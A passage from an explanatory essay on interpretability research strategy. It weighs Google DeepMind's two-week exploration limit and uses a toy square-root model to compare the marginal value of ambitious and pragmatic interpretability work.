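The disagreement starts to affect decisions when a project has run for a while without producing anything useful. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration is meant for this situation. When the time is up, the team suggests discussing the results with someone outside the project, because researchers can easily spend months on a question that interests them without deciding to.

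An objection is that most of the value of basic science may come from a few unpredictable discoveries, which may take much longer than two weeks to look promising. Suppose a researcher has 20 weeks, enough for ten two-week explorations or one long one, and any exploration, short or long, has a one-in-ten chance of success. The long exploration is then the better choice if its success would be worth more than ten times as much as a short one's. People who believe in rare, very valuable breakthroughs think such cases are common enough to matter.

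The team accepts that the objection might be right and offers softer advice, which is to "check in after two weeks" and continue if there are still ideas or signs of progress. It also allows more time for slow work such as developing new architectures. The limit applies to each approach, so a researcher who gets nowhere in two weeks can try another approach to the same problem.

The strict and soft versions can lead to different decisions. The strict version allows only one extension, so it might have ended the project Lindsey supervised on the Assistant persona after four weeks, before the team had found anything. The soft version would have let that project continue, but it would let almost any project continue, because researchers seldom run out of ideas about a question they enjoy. The soft version therefore depends heavily on whether the colleague from outside the project is willing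 to say that the work isn't making progress.

A short check is also better at catching mistaken ideas than useless ones. A prediction can fail within days, but a correct idea that will be useful only after several other discoveries may look as unproductive after two weeks as one that will never be useful.

### The next researcher and the whole field

In its main recommendation, Google DeepMind says that the marginal researcher, meaning the next person choosing what to work on, is more likely to have an impact through pragmatic work. It explicitly doesn't say that ambitious work should stop.

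Suppose that a field has 100 researchers, of whom 90 do ambitious work and 10 do pragmatic work. Ambitious work by *n* people is worth 3√*n* in total, and pragmatic work by *n* people is worth 2√*n*. The square root means that each new person adds less than the last, as would happen if people took the best projects first. The next researcher would add:

ambitious: 3√91 − 3√90 ≈ 0.16

pragmatic: 2√11 − 2√10 ≈ 0.31

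The next researcher should choose pragmatic work, because one more person adds about twice as much there as in ambitious work, even though ambitious work is worth more when the same number of people do each.

The best division of the 100 is the one where an extra person would add the same amount to either side. If *a* people do ambitious work and *b* do pragmatic work, this happens when:

3 / (2√*a*) = 2 / (2√*b*), so *a*/*b* = (3/2)² = 9/4

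That gives about 69 ambitious researchers and 31 pragmatic ones.

| Ambitious | Pragmatic | Total value | Next ambitious researcher adds | Next pragmatic researcher adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 34.8 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 69 | 31 | 36.1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 43 | 57 | 34.8 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 100 | 20.0 | 3.00 | 0.10 |

Someone could therefore consistently advise the next researcher to do pragmatic work while believing that most of the field should do ambitious work. The advice is good for about the first 21 people who switch and bad for those after them. If 47 switched, the field would be slightly worse off than at the start, and if all 90 did, it would lose more than 40% of its value. A widely read post gives this advice to many people at once, so each of them needs some idea of how many others are following it.

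The result also depends on the invented values. If ambitious work were worth 6√*n*, the original division of 90 to 10 would already be best, because (6/2)² = 9. So two people could agree about how many researchers do each kind of work and still give opposite advice. Someone who shares Richard Ngo's doubt that engineering-type work reliably reduces risk might think much pragmatic work is worth almost nothing, and would then recommend ambitious work no matter how many people were already doing it.

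The example assumes that neither kind of work helps the other, which is probably wrong. OpenAI hopes that circuits in small models will guide investigations of large ones. Google DeepMind's team took up sparse autoencoders as a possible way to interpret any activation, and now values them as a tool for discovering unexpected things in models. If ambitious work often helps pragmatic work, the best share of researchers doing ambitious work is higher than 69%.

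Some of the real disagreement is as small as the example suggests. The commenter who told Gao that full understanding is unattainable thinks the two of them may not disagree much about what to do. Another commenter is glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have chosen complementary approaches, as long as both keep publishing their results.

Google DeepMind gave its advice in December 2025, when it believed that most of the field wasn't taking a pragmatic approach. A year later, Anthropic's team had moved the same way. If enough others have followed, another researcher may add more by doing ambitious work, especially at a university, where researchers can rarely audit the newest models. Existing estimates of who is doing what are too rough to settle this.
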